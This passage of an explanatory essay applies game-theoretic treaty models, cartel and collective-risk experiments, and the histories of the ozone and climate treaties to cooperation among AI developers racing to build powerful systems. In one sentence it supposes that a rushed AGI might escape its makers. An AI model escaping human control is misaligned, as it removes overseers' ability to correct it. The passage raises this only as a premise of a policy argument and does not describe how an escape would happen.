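Here $c$ is the cost of cooperating, $b$ is what each cooperating country adds to a defector's payoff, and $d$ is what it adds to a cooperator's. Barrett assumes that $c > d \geq b > 0$, so a country that cooperates alone is worse off for doing so. He also assumes that in any single round a country does better by defecting, whatever the others do, and that the world as a whole gains from each additional cooperator. These assumptions make the game a prisoner's dilemma with $N$ players.

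Countries that play the game repeatedly can all threaten to defect forever once anybody defects. If they care enough about the future, this threat would keep any number of countries cooperating. Barrett doubts that anyone would believe it, because after a defection all the countries would do better by forgiving it and starting again. He therefore adds a requirement that the countries carrying out a punishment must never prefer, as a group, to call it off.

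A milder strategy can meet this requirement. A country that defects has to cooperate for one round while all the others defect, and then everyone returns to cooperating. During the round of punishment only one country is cooperating, so each of the others gets $b$. If they forgave the defector, all $N$ would cooperate and each would get $-c + dN$. They will carry out the punishment only if

$$b \geq -c + dN, \quad \text{or} \quad N \leq \frac{b+c}{d}$$

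Barrett reaches the same condition, and his examples fit it. The limit is two countries if $b = d = 3$ and $c = 4$, four if $b = 2$, $d = 3$ and $c = 10$, and 150 if $b = d = 1$ and $c = 149$. He also shows that a weaker punishment wouldn't help. If only some of the others defected, those still cooperating would be worse off than if everybody forgave, so they would press for forgiveness.

The agreement holds only if full cooperation is worth no more to each member than having one other country cooperate. In the table, $c = 1$ and $b = d$.

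| $b$ | Players | Each player's gain if all cooperate | What each punisher gets | Can all hold together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes, just |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 3 | 1.7 | 0.9 | No |
| 0.005 (1/199) | 200 | 0.005 | 0.005 | Yes, just |

With $b$ at 0.9, cooperation among three players is so valuable that two of them would each lose 0.8 by punishing the third for defecting. The third knows this and defects. Two hundred countries can sustain cooperation, but only if each makes a net gain of about 0.005 from spending 1, so that together they spend 200 to receive 201. Barrett concludes that countries are least able to cooperate when they would gain most from it. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) had already found that such agreements achieve little when many countries share a resource.

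Having few countries still helps when full cooperation fails. In a second version of the model, countries first decide whether to sign a treaty, and the signatories then act together and always comply. The number of signatories is the smallest whole number above $c/d$. With $b$ and $d$ at 0.9, two countries sign, whether the world has three countries or 200. Each cooperating country adds the same amount to the total, so two out of three achieve two thirds of the possible gain and two out of 200 achieve 1 per cent. Since all signatories comply, the obstacle must be the countries that stay out.

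The only punishment in these models is to stop cooperating. This would be a strange punishment for AI, because a country that dropped its own safeguards in response to another doing so would add to the danger it faces. Refusing to sell chips to the defector might hurt the punisher much less, and Barrett notes that outside penalties such as trade sanctions, which the Montreal Protocol used, can support more cooperation than his condition allows. He also warns against applying the theory to companies without adjustment. Companies can sign contracts that courts enforce, unless competition law forbids them to cooperate at all. If all the leading developers were in one country, its government could pass a law, and the agreement wouldn't need to enforce itself.

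### When large agreements can hold

Barrett's pessimism became the standard view among economists who study environmental treaties. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, argue that it depends on an assumption about costs that economists had no general reason to make. In a model where countries choose how much to cut and the benefit is proportional to the total, they confirm that a stable agreement never has more than three members if marginal costs are convex, meaning that each further cut raises marginal cost by at least as much as the last. Without that assumption, a stable agreement can be arbitrarily large, even if the potential gains are large.

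A country that joins a climate agreement has to make emissions cuts that cost it more than they benefit it, but the existing members will cut more in response because their cuts now benefit one more member. A country gains from joining if this response is large enough.

For example, suppose that ten countries each gain $1 from every tonne that any of them cuts, and that each can cut one tonne for $2. If all ten did so, each would make a net gain of $8, but a country that left would get $9 from the other nine's cuts and pay nothing, so it would leave. Now suppose a new technology lets each country cut four more tonnes at $9.50 a tonne. Ten members would use it, since each tonne is worth $10 to them together, but nine wouldn't, since it would be worth only $9 to them. With all ten inside, each receives $50 and pays $40, for a net gain of $10. If one left, the others would stop using the new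 technology and the leaver would get only $9, so each country stays without being threatened.

An agreement of two would also be stable in this example, so the technology makes a large agreement possible but does not guarantee one. Karp and Simon still show that coalitions need not be small. An AI safety programme might have this structure if its members would pay for its most expensive part only when every important developer took part, but nobody seems to have established that any programme has this structure.

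### Sums, weakest links and best shots

All these models assume that contributions add up. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that contributions to some public goods combine differently, and Barrett later applied his classification to global problems. A sea wall around a low island is a weakest-link good if the islanders each build the stretch along their own coast, because the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. With a best-shot good, only the largest effort counts, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and one finds it. Cutting greenhouse gases is a summation good, because every tonne counts the same.

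Partial cooperation on a summation good still helps, whereas half a wall around the island keeps out no water. If countries responsible for half of the world's emissions cut theirs in half, total emissions fall by a quarter, as long as the other countries don't emit more in response.

People have less reason to free-ride on a weakest-link good, because someone who leaves his stretch of a shared flood wall low gets flooded too. But nobody gains from building higher than the lowest stretch, so people may all build low if they expect others to. A member who can't afford to build, or doesn't mind flooding, also leaves the rest unprotected. Failure therefore becomes much more likely as the group grows. If each member is independently 95 per cent likely to do his part, the chance that they all do is 77 per cent with five members and 8 per cent with fifty.

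One careless AI developer may undo the restraint of the others in the same way. If four companies decline to release a model that could help someone make a pathogen and the fifth publishes the parameters of a similar one, the four have only delayed the danger. The risk of accidents, however, can be closer to the sum of each developer's risk. If each of five developers has an independent 2 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 9.6 per cent. If four of them eliminate their own risk, it falls to 2 per cent, even though the fifth has changed nothing. The reduction would be smaller if customers and investors moved from the four careful companies to the fifth, or if the fifth took more risks because it now had a chance of winning.

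Some safety research is a best-shot good. If one company finds a reliable way to detect deception in models and publishes it, all the others can use it. If the benefit to that company alone justifies the cost, the group is what Olson calls privileged, and the main remaining problem is to keep several companies from wasting money on the same search.

### Races between developers

A developer that slows down to be careful bears the cost of its precautions and may also lose to a less careful rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that race to build the first very powerful AI and can speed up by skimping on safety. In the model, additional teams and greater enmity between teams can both raise the risk of disaster, especially if taking risks contributes more to winning than skill does. More surprisingly, the risk also rises when the teams know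 more about one another's capabilities.

In a simple model of an AI race, each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and 1. Each team then chooses a level of safety, also between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI does no harm if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Each team cares only about winning the race itself without its AI doing harm.

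If skills are public, the leading team can set its safety level no higher than its lead over the next team, or the runner-up could overtake it by taking no precautions. The average lead is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. If nobody knows any team's skill, even their own, each team has to balance safety against its chance of winning without knowing how close the race is. The best safety level is then 0.5 with two teams and 0.2 with five. The resulting chances of disaster are as follows.

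| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 teams | 50% | 67% |
| 5 teams | 80% | 83% |

A single team would have no reason to take any risk. With more than one team, the risk depends on how hostile they are to each other as well as how many there are. If each of two teams valued a safe win by its rival half as much as its own, the risk with public skills would fall from 67 to 42 per cent. These percentages come from assumptions chosen for convenience and are not estimates of the actual danger from AI, but the direction of each effect is easy to understand. A team with a large lead can give up some of it to improve safety, and large leads are rare when many teams compete.

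Members of an agreement need to see whether the others are keeping it, but if they also learn how close their rivals are, they may race harder. An inspector could presumably avoid some of this by reporting on each company's precautions while keeping its technical progress secret, although the two may be hard to separate in practice.

A race is also less dangerous if winning is worth less. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, concede in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that being first may not bring much advantage, since later entrants can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes. They analyze what they describe as one of the more pessimistic cases, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. In that case, a company cuts its spending on safety to move ahead, its rivals do the same to keep up, and they all end up in roughly the same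 positions as before, with more dangerous products. Askell and her colleagues think drug companies avoid this outcome because regulation, liability and the market already make unsafe products expensive for whoever sells them.

They identify five factors that make a company more likely to cooperate, which in their usage means keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety:

- high trust, or confidence that others will cooperate;
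- shared upside, a large gain when everyone cooperates;
- low exposure, a small loss for a company that cooperates when others do not;
- low advantage, a small gain from defecting while others cooperate;
- shared downside, a large loss when everyone defects.

The factors interact, and trust by itself may achieve nothing. Suppose a company gets 10 if it and its rival are both careful, −5 if only it is careful, 8 if only its rival is, and 0 if neither is. If $p$ is the chance that the rival is careful, the company does better by being careful when $10p - 5(1-p) > 8p$, which requires $p$ to be above about 71 per cent. If the loss from being the only careful one were 1 instead of 5, a chance above about 33 per cent would be enough. But if the company could get 12 by cutting corners while its rival was careful, it would do so even if it were certain of the rival's care. The companies would then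 be in a prisoner's dilemma, and meetings to build trust would be useless until something, such as a penalty, reduced the reward for defecting. If that reward were 8 again, evidence that the outcome is terrible when both companies cut corners could make trust unnecessary. For example, if that outcome were worth −10 to each instead of 0, each would do better by being careful, however little it trusted the other.

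### Whether the game repeats

A threat of punishment works only if there is a later round in which to carry it out. Askell and colleagues note that if AI progress is rapid enough, responsible development may be closer to a game that companies play once, which would weaken their reasons to cooperate. The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) builds a broader argument on this point. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a person.

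The post contrasts AGI with overfishing and climate change, where defecting becomes less attractive over time. Nobody profits from an overfished sea, the damage is visible, and countries that meet for decades can reward and punish one another. AI capabilities, however, don't run out with use, outsiders can't easily see a rival's lead or a decline in its safety culture, and the first to build AGI might end the competition permanently. Nuclear weapons also offered a decisive advantage, but a country hit by a first strike could retaliate, and countries could detect their rivals' nuclear tests. According to the post, neither is likely to be true of AGI.

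The more a player can gain by defecting, the more likely another round must be for cooperation to be the better choice. Two of Barrett's players with $b$ at 0.9 each gain 0.8 a round by cooperating. One that defects gets 0.9 once, and then nothing if the other never cooperates again. Cooperation is then the better choice if the chance of another round is at least 11 per cent. If defecting brought 9 instead of 0.9, that chance would have to be at least 91 per cent. If both players knew which round was the last, they would defect in it, which would leave them no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

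The post offers a strong objection to its own argument. A company wins the prize only if it can control what it builds, and racing makes control less likely. If developers came to believe that a rushed AGI would probably escape its makers, each would prefer to be careful as long as the others were. They would still need assurance that the others were being careful, but they would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma. The claim that there are no repeated rounds is also a forecast about how AI development ends. At present the leading developers release new models every few months, which gives them many chances to respond to one another.

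The comparison probably also makes climate change look easier to solve than it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, climate change is a free-rider problem among nations that last for centuries, but a worse problem among the people alive at any one time. Much of the harm from their emissions falls on later generations, so they may not be better off even if everyone cuts emissions. People who run AI companies expect to be alive for the disaster they fear if it is only years away. This gives them a selfish reason to be careful that many polluters lack, but it will have little effect if they believe their rivals will go ahead anyway.

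### Why a few producers can resist regulation

If developers don't restrain themselves, a government may try to make them, but a group that finds it easy to act together can also unite against a regulator. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, Olson argued that in a democracy the interests of tightly integrated minorities tend to prevail over those of a more loosely affiliated majority.

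Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five companies $200 million and would be worth $20 to each of 100 million people. The rule would cost $1 billion in total and bring $2 billion in benefits, so the country should adopt it. But if a $50 million lobbying campaign would probably defeat it, any one of the companies would gain by paying for the whole campaign, which makes the five a privileged group. Hardly anyone would spend an afternoon defending a benefit of $20, particularly if their letter would be one of millions. Inspection is affordable because there are few firms, but for the same reason the firms can easily organise opposition.

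Large groups sometimes lobby well. Farmers are numerous, which is partly why their runoff is hard to regulate, yet many countries have powerful farm lobbies. Olson explained the strength of large lobbying organisations as a by-product of their other activities. People join for services that only members receive, and their fees also pay for political work.

Other theorists dispute the rule itself. The cost of getting a law passed hardly depends on how many people it benefits. Oliver and Marwell expect larger groups to do better in such cases because they are more likely to include a few people with the money and the interest to act. A single rich donor who worries about AI could pay for a campaign that protects 100 million people. *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) finds that larger groups are also more effective if the burden of lobbying on each person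 rises steeply enough with effort. If each person's burden is the square of the hours they work, 100 hours of lobbying impose a total burden of 100 when 100 people work one hour each, and 2,000 when five people work 20 hours each.

Which of these applies depends on the kind of lobbying. Citizens who write letters or go to meetings have limited time, so spreading the work among many of them helps. A company can hire a tenth lobbyist for about the same price as the ninth, so adding more lobbying probably gets harder much more slowly for companies than for citizens. Olson's prediction therefore seems most reliable for influence that companies can buy. It also assumes that the companies want the same thing, which AI developers may not. A company that already spends heavily on safety loses little from a rule that makes its rivals do the same, and could even fund a campaign for that rule.

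## Laboratory experiments on group size, communication and shared penalties

Outside the laboratory, large and small groups differ in many ways besides their size, such as how much their members gain by cheating and whether they can talk. An experimenter can change one of these and keep the others the same. Much of this work comes from economists who study cartels. Their subjects, usually students, each run an imaginary firm and receive its profits in cash. All the firms earn more if they limit output or keep prices high, but each could earn even more by raising its own output or cutting its own price. Governments want to prevent this kind of cooperation because it harms customers, but the firms' problem is much like that of AI developers in a race.

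The students in these experiments typically earn €10 to €20 for an hour or two. Their choices can show whether adding a player or a chat window makes restraint more likely, but they are a poor guide to how often companies would hold back with billions of dollars at stake.

### From two firms to four

*Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) compared markets of two to five firms that could not communicate, and found some collusion with two firms and none with four or five. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) combined a meta-analysis of earlier experiments with two new ones that had 368 participants. It found that collusion declines from two firms to three and again from three to four. The second decline may be small, since Horstmann's doctoral thesis, *Tacit Collusion in Oligopolies and Regulated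 Industries* (2016), had found three and four firms equally competitive.

Many such experiments stopped after about 50 rounds, which may not have given players time to learn. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, had 72 students in California play 1,200 rounds of four seconds each, in groups of two or three. The students didn't know how output affected profit, but after each round they saw what everyone had produced and earned. At first they copied whoever had earned the most. That was usually the player with the highest output, so output rose and profits fell. Later they began to match one another's output, so a player who produced more gained only briefly before the others followed.

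By the last 400 rounds, the median profit in pairs was 68.5 points out of a possible 69. In groups of three it was 26.7 out of 49, slightly more than the 23.3 that each would have earned at the Nash equilibrium, where no firm can gain by changing its output alone. The students knew how many rounds there would be, which in theory should have prevented any cooperation, but many pairs cooperated until close to the end.

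Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015), in a comment also titled *From Imitation to Collusion*, ran 1,200 rounds with 12 students in pairs and 24 in groups of four. Three of the six pairs kept output at the level that maximised their joint profit, but none of the six groups of four did so for long. In the last 400 rounds, pairs earned on average 93 per cent of the full-cooperation profit and groups of four earned 36 per cent, less than they would have earned at the Nash equilibrium. Six groups of each size are too few for precise estimates, but practice clearly helped pairs much more than it helped groups of four.

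In the experiment by Friedman and his colleagues, even the pairs needed about 100 rounds, or nearly seven minutes, to leave the competitive phase. If each major AI model release counted as a round, companies that each released four a year would need 25 years to reach 100 rounds.

### Group size when the temptation stays the same

Small groups may cooperate more because their members gain less by cheating. In the market that Oechssler and colleagues used, a firm that cheated on a single, fully cooperative partner could raise its profit for a round by 12.5 per cent, compared with 56 per cent in a group of four. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* concludes that smaller groups of firms collude more because of such differences in incentives, or because of how readily the cooperative choice comes to mind, and not purely because of the number of firms.

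Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, kept incentives the same across group sizes. They had 142 subjects in Düsseldorf play prisoner's dilemmas in groups of two, three, four, six and nine. Each subject played 21 games, which lasted a minute on average, and the groups changed after every game. In one of three sets of payoffs, each player earned 14 if everyone cooperated and 10 if everyone defected, while a lone defector earned 18 and a lone cooperator 6, regardless of group size.

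Cooperation still fell steadily as groups grew. About half of the subjects could only cooperate or defect, and they cooperated 57 per cent of the time in pairs and 13 per cent of the time in groups of nine. Pairs and groups of three cooperated more as they gained experience. Groups of four or more did not, and their members hardly ever all cooperated at once.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the decline to uncertainty about what the others will do. Suppose a player plans to cooperate until somebody defects, and then to defect for the rest of the game. Cooperation will last only if all $N-1$ other players start out the same way. If each of them does so with an independent chance $p$, the chance that they all do is $p^{N-1}$. With the payoffs above, the plan is better than defecting from the start only if

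$$p \geq \left(\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\right)^{\frac{1}{N-1}}$$

where $\delta$, about 0.9983, is the chance that the game continues for another tenth of a second. In a pair, the player needs to think it only 0.2 per cent likely that the other will cooperate. In a group of four, the figure is 12 per cent for each of the others, and in a group of nine it is 45 per cent. A larger group therefore needs more trust even when cheating pays no better.

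The other subjects could choose any level of cooperation from none to full. They cooperated much less, although one might expect small steps to help people build trust. If companies behave similarly, a promise to be somewhat more careful may be harder to sustain than a rule that each company either keeps or breaks.

Large groups don't always do worse than small ones. Martínez-Martínez and Normann cite an experiment by Diederich and colleagues (2016), in which 1,110 subjects contributed to a public good in groups of 10, 40 and 100, and the larger groups contributed more. They also cite one by Nosenzo and colleagues (2015), in which groups of eight did better than groups of four when each member's return from a contribution was low, but worse when it was high. In such games, a contribution usually brings each member the same benefit whatever the group's size, as does the phone call about a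 power cut in Oliver and Marwell's example.

### Communication

Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, let firms communicate, which none of the cartel experiments described so far had allowed. Their subjects were 168 students in Exeter, who played as firms in markets of two, four, six or eight. Each firm named a price from 0 to 100. Production cost nothing, and the firm with the lowest price got all the customers. In the main experiment, six groups of each size played 29 rounds without communicating, then 24 rounds with a minute of typed chat before each.

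| Firms | Average price in silence | Average price with chat |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

Prices rose in all 24 markets when firms could chat, even though nothing they typed was binding. Eight firms that could chat kept prices slightly higher than two firms that couldn't. Groups of four gained most from chat, because pairs already cooperated fairly well without it and larger groups found cooperation harder even with it. The evidence that groups of four gain most is modest, because only the difference between four firms and two came close to statistical significance (p = 0.055). Fonseca and Normann also warn against applying their exact numbers to other markets.

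Game theory doesn't fully explain why talking helped so much. A firm that undercuts its $n-1$ partners takes the whole profit once instead of a share of $1/n$ in every round, so collusion is worthwhile only if the chance of another round is at least $(n-1)/n$. For eight firms the threshold is 87.5 per cent, but the chance of another round was 83.3 per cent from the 21st round of each phase. In theory, eight firms should therefore have failed to collude whether they talked or not.

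Talking could do harm if it helped players agree to forgive a cheat, which is the problem in Barrett's treaty model. But Fonseca and Normann report that earlier experiments don't clearly show this effect. In one of them, by Cooper and Kühn (2009), players were more likely to agree on prices when they could renegotiate.

The benefit of talking can also last after the talking stops. Six additional groups of four chatted in the first phase and played in silence in the second. Their average price in silence was 67, compared with 6 for the groups that had never talked. But talking was less effective at repairing cooperation. Once a group's price had fallen, its members seldom got it back to 100, even if they could still chat.

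Studies of real cartels have found no simple relationship between the number of firms and collusion. According to Fonseca and Normann, this may be because economists see only the cartels that firms chose to form and the authorities caught. Two firms that can keep prices high without talking have little reason to risk an illegal meeting. If there are between four and eight leading AI developers, they are in the range where, in experiments, cooperation without talking almost always failed and talking helped considerably, although competition law may limit what they can discuss.

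### A catastrophe that everyone shares

The firms in these markets lost only profits when cooperation failed. In other experiments, the whole group risks disaster unless its members contribute enough to prevent it. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced this game. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeats part of the experiment, describes the original design. Six players started with €40 each, and in each of ten rounds they could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they hadn't contributed. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

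A player who contributes an equal share of €20 to a successful group keeps the other €20. A player who contributes nothing to a group that fails keeps an average of €36 if the risk of losing the money is 10 per cent, €20 if it is 50 per cent and €4 if it is 90 per cent. Success is therefore clearly better for everyone only at the highest risk, and even then only about half of the groups reached the target. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* finds that groups in a similar game did better when members could share their feelings and expectations, although this made no difference to committed free riders.

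In Milinski's game, the players knew exactly how much they had to raise. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players don't know the amount. They put 400 students in Magdeburg into 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. In the basic version, everyone lost €15 unless the group bought at least 150 chips. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and announced how many chips they intended to buy, but neither was binding.

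| What the students knew | Average chips per group | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150, loss of €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold of 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss of €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss between €10 and €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold made it collapse. If a group is on course for exactly 150 chips and knows that it needs 150, a member who saves €1 by skipping a chip loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip after the hundredth lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. With €15 at stake, that reduction is worth 15 cents to the buyer, who also receives the usual 5 cents. A self-interested member would not pay €1 for this,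 even though the chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole.

Uncertainty about the threshold also made students less likely to keep their pledges. When the threshold was known, 98 per cent of them bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When it was unknown, they pledged slightly more on average, but about four in five bought fewer than they had pledged. The two groups that failed with a known threshold did so because one member in each bought far fewer chips than promised.

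Every group had ten members, so group size can't explain these differences. AI developers are probably closer to the groups with an unknown threshold, because nobody knows how capable a model has to be before it could cause a catastrophe. Having only a few developers may therefore help less than the cartel experiments suggest. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend creating a strong reason to cooperate that doesn't depend on the natural threshold, such as trade sanctions. Groups still seem to cooperate more when they know there is a threshold somewhere than when there isn't one, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

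In the Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?*, Milinski accepts that real climate negotiations are more complex than such games but maintains that the game represents the basic interaction correctly. Unlike the players, however, diplomats and chief executives act on behalf of other people. Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016), in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, therefore let players elect representatives to decide for them, and vote them out after each game. Players favoured representatives who contributed little themselves and left fairer players to make up the shortfall. Students who play only for themselves may thus be a misleading model of governments that have to win elections.

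### Charging a group for its total pollution

With an ambient tax, the regulator creates the shared penalty on purpose. Spraggon (1998), in *Exogenous Targeting Instruments as a Solution to Group Moral Hazards*, tested four versions, some with a charge that depended on how far the group was from its target, as Segerson had proposed, and others with a fixed penalty for missing it.

A fixed penalty can leave a group stuck over the limit. Suppose three farms are allowed to release a total of 300 kilograms of fertiliser, and two of them release 200 each. The third can't bring the group under the limit even by releasing nothing, so the penalty gives it no reason to cut. A charge like Segerson's avoids this problem. Spraggon found that a suitable scheme could bring a group's total closer to the level that was best for society.

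A group can meet its pollution target even when its members divide the cuts inefficiently. *Exogenous Targeting Instruments with Heterogeneous Agents* reports six sessions in which some polluters differed from others. The groups could again reach the target, but with substantial inefficiency and inequality. In another experiment, Spraggon gave subjects less information. This had no significant effect on the group's total but reduced efficiency, because some subjects cut too much or chose more or less at random. These errors matter less for a lake, where algae growth depends only on total pollution, than for a risk where one careless member could cause a disaster alone.

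François Cochard, Marc Willinger and Anastasios Xepapadeas (2005) compared an ambient tax with a tax on inputs, a fine on the whole group, and a scheme that taxed the group above a target and subsidized it below. The ambient tax and the input tax both worked well. The scheme with the subsidy was unreliable and left subjects worse off than no regulation. This may be because, as Millock and Salanié's theory suggests, members who cooperate can earn the subsidy many times over by cutting pollution far more than is worthwhile, whereas a plain tax gives them nothing for going below the target. The risk of such excessive cuts is probably greatest when a regulator offers the subsidy to a few companies that talk regularly.

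## Ozone-depleting chemicals and greenhouse gases compared

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol cans and plastic foam. CFCs destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet light. Like carbon dioxide, they last for decades and spread around the globe, so they do the same damage wherever they are released. Governments report cutting CFCs and related chemicals by about 98 per cent since 1990. Over the same period, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by about 70 per cent. One obvious explanation is that a few companies made CFCs, whereas nearly everyone burns fuel. If that is the whole explanation, it should encourage anyone who hopes to govern a few AI developers.

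### How the CFC producers came to accept a treaty

Five companies dominated the CFC industry: DuPont and Allied Chemical in the United States, Hoechst in Germany, ICI in Britain and Atochem in France. The sociologist Reiner Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, takes this count from the political scientist Robert Falkner. After the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, the producers disputed the science and resisted regulation for about a decade. Their small number at first helped them oppose governments together, much as Olson's theory of lobbying would predict.

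American consumers acted first, and many switched to roll-on deodorants, pump sprays and cans that used butane, all of which companies already knew how to make. In 1977 the United States adopted a partial ban on CFCs in spray cans. American producers complained that the ban gave their European rivals an unfair advantage, and the US government began to press for the same restrictions abroad. Grundmann thinks this may explain why American producers reconsidered their opposition from 1986, when the Europeans were still pointing to scientific uncertainty.

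DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1986 that it would support an international cap on the growth of CFC emissions. According to Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, this decision ended the industry's united front. DuPont had spent some $70 million researching substitutes in the late 1970s, and it revived the programme in 1986. Many observers suspected that it wanted a treaty to create a market for substitutes that it was well placed to capture.

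Suppose, using invented figures, that two companies each earn $50 million a year from CFCs. The substitutes cost more, so nobody will buy them while CFCs are legal. After a ban, the substitutes would earn $80 million a year for the company with better research and $40 million for its rival. The first company should therefore support the ban and the second should oppose it. The actual companies roughly fit this pattern, since Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. But DuPont was also responding to stronger evidence that CFCs damage ozone, and the timing of its research doesn't show which motive mattered more.

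Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before the science was settled. Grundmann points out that a panel of experts did not report a worldwide decline in ozone until 1988, and even then did not agree on the causes. But by the time governments signed, the discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica had made the danger seem urgent.

### Limits, trade measures and a fund

The original treaty only required industrialised countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the members agreed to phase out CFCs entirely by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrialised countries forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. The treaty limits both production and consumption, which it defines as production plus imports minus exports. Governments could therefore count CFCs at a small number of factories and ports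 instead of inspecting refrigerators.

Members also had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop selling to them. A country that stayed out risked losing its suppliers and customers. The treaty took effect only after at least 11 parties accounting for two thirds of world consumption had ratified it, to make sure that enough countries were members when the trade restrictions began.

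In 1990 the members of the ozone treaty created a fund, paid for by industrialised countries, to cover the extra cost of giving up CFCs in poorer countries. It has since provided more than $4 billion. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. Both could have built large CFC industries, and the fund was one of their conditions for joining. Grundmann's claim that developing countries played no role in the treaty seems true only of its first years.

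The limits became stricter as the companies found substitutes. Falkner reports that in 1988 nobody expected commercial production of HFC-134a, the leading candidate for refrigerators, before 1993. A year later DuPont announced that it would start production by the end of 1990, and ICI was a few months behind. Thirteen producers had pooled their toxicity tests, although they competed fiercely to sell the substitutes. Governments never seriously considered running such research themselves, so they depended on the companies to tell them how fast a phase-out could go.

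This dependence gave the companies influence over the rules. DuPont and Atochem invested in both HCFCs, which damage ozone less than CFCs do, and HFCs, which contain no chlorine. ICI moved more decisively to HFCs. The United States then became more lenient towards HCFCs and most European governments became stricter, a near reversal of their positions before 1987. Industry and officials largely ignored early warnings that both substitutes might need regulation too. HFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the treaty's members agreed to phase them down.

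### Illegal production of CFC-11

Every country was supposed to have stopped making CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make the bubbles in insulating foam, by 2010. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that someone was apparently still producing it.

Montzka's team inferred the rise in CFC-11 emissions from measurements of the air. Suppose the atmosphere holds 100 units of a gas and sunlight breaks down two each year. If the total falls by only one, emissions must have added one. The team found that the decline in CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012, and calculated that emissions had risen by roughly 13,000 tonnes a year, or a quarter. Changes in the winds could explain only part of the slowdown. Old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, but the team thought faster leaks were an unlikely cause. The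 difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, so the new source was probably in the north. Measurements in Hawaii suggested that it was in eastern Asia.

In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese foam companies had admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In May 2019 Matthew Rigby and his colleagues published measurements from one station in South Korea and another in Japan. The instruments recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind came from certain directions. The scientists traced the winds backwards in computer models and attributed about 7,000 tonnes a year of new emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This was between 40 and 60 per cent of the global increase. There were too few stations elsewhere to locate the rest.

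About seven years passed between the start of the increase in CFC-11 emissions and the study that located its main source. Global emissions fell sharply in 2019, after the Chinese government began inspections and arrests, and scientists confirmed the fall in 2021. The extra CFC-11 will probably delay the ozone layer's recovery by no more than a few years. The slow response was tolerable because the harm accumulates gradually.

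The episode also shows that a concentrated industry may not stay concentrated. CFC-11 is fairly easy to make, so small factories could supply it after the large companies stopped. Instruments in other countries exposed these factories by detecting their emissions. A company that secretly trains a dangerous AI model releases nothing comparable into the air for such instruments to detect.

### Climate agreements from Kyoto to COP31

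Governments adopted a climate convention in 1992, five years after the Montreal Protocol. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries agreed to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of 5 per cent below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. The United States signed but never ratified it, and developing countries had no targets. After negotiators failed to agree on a successor in Copenhagen in 2009, the Paris Agreement of 2015 instead let each country choose its own pledge. Countries review the pledges periodically in the hope of strengthening them. The shared aim is to keep warming well below 2°C, and ideally to 1.5°C.

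The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares these pledges with the emissions cuts needed. Its latest Emissions Gap Report puts global emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). That is about 0.1 billion tonnes less than in 2024, which is too small a change to show whether emissions have peaked. UNEP has concluded that warming will pass 1.5°C. Even in the report's scenario with the least overshoot, warming reaches 1.7 or 1.8°C around the middle of the century.

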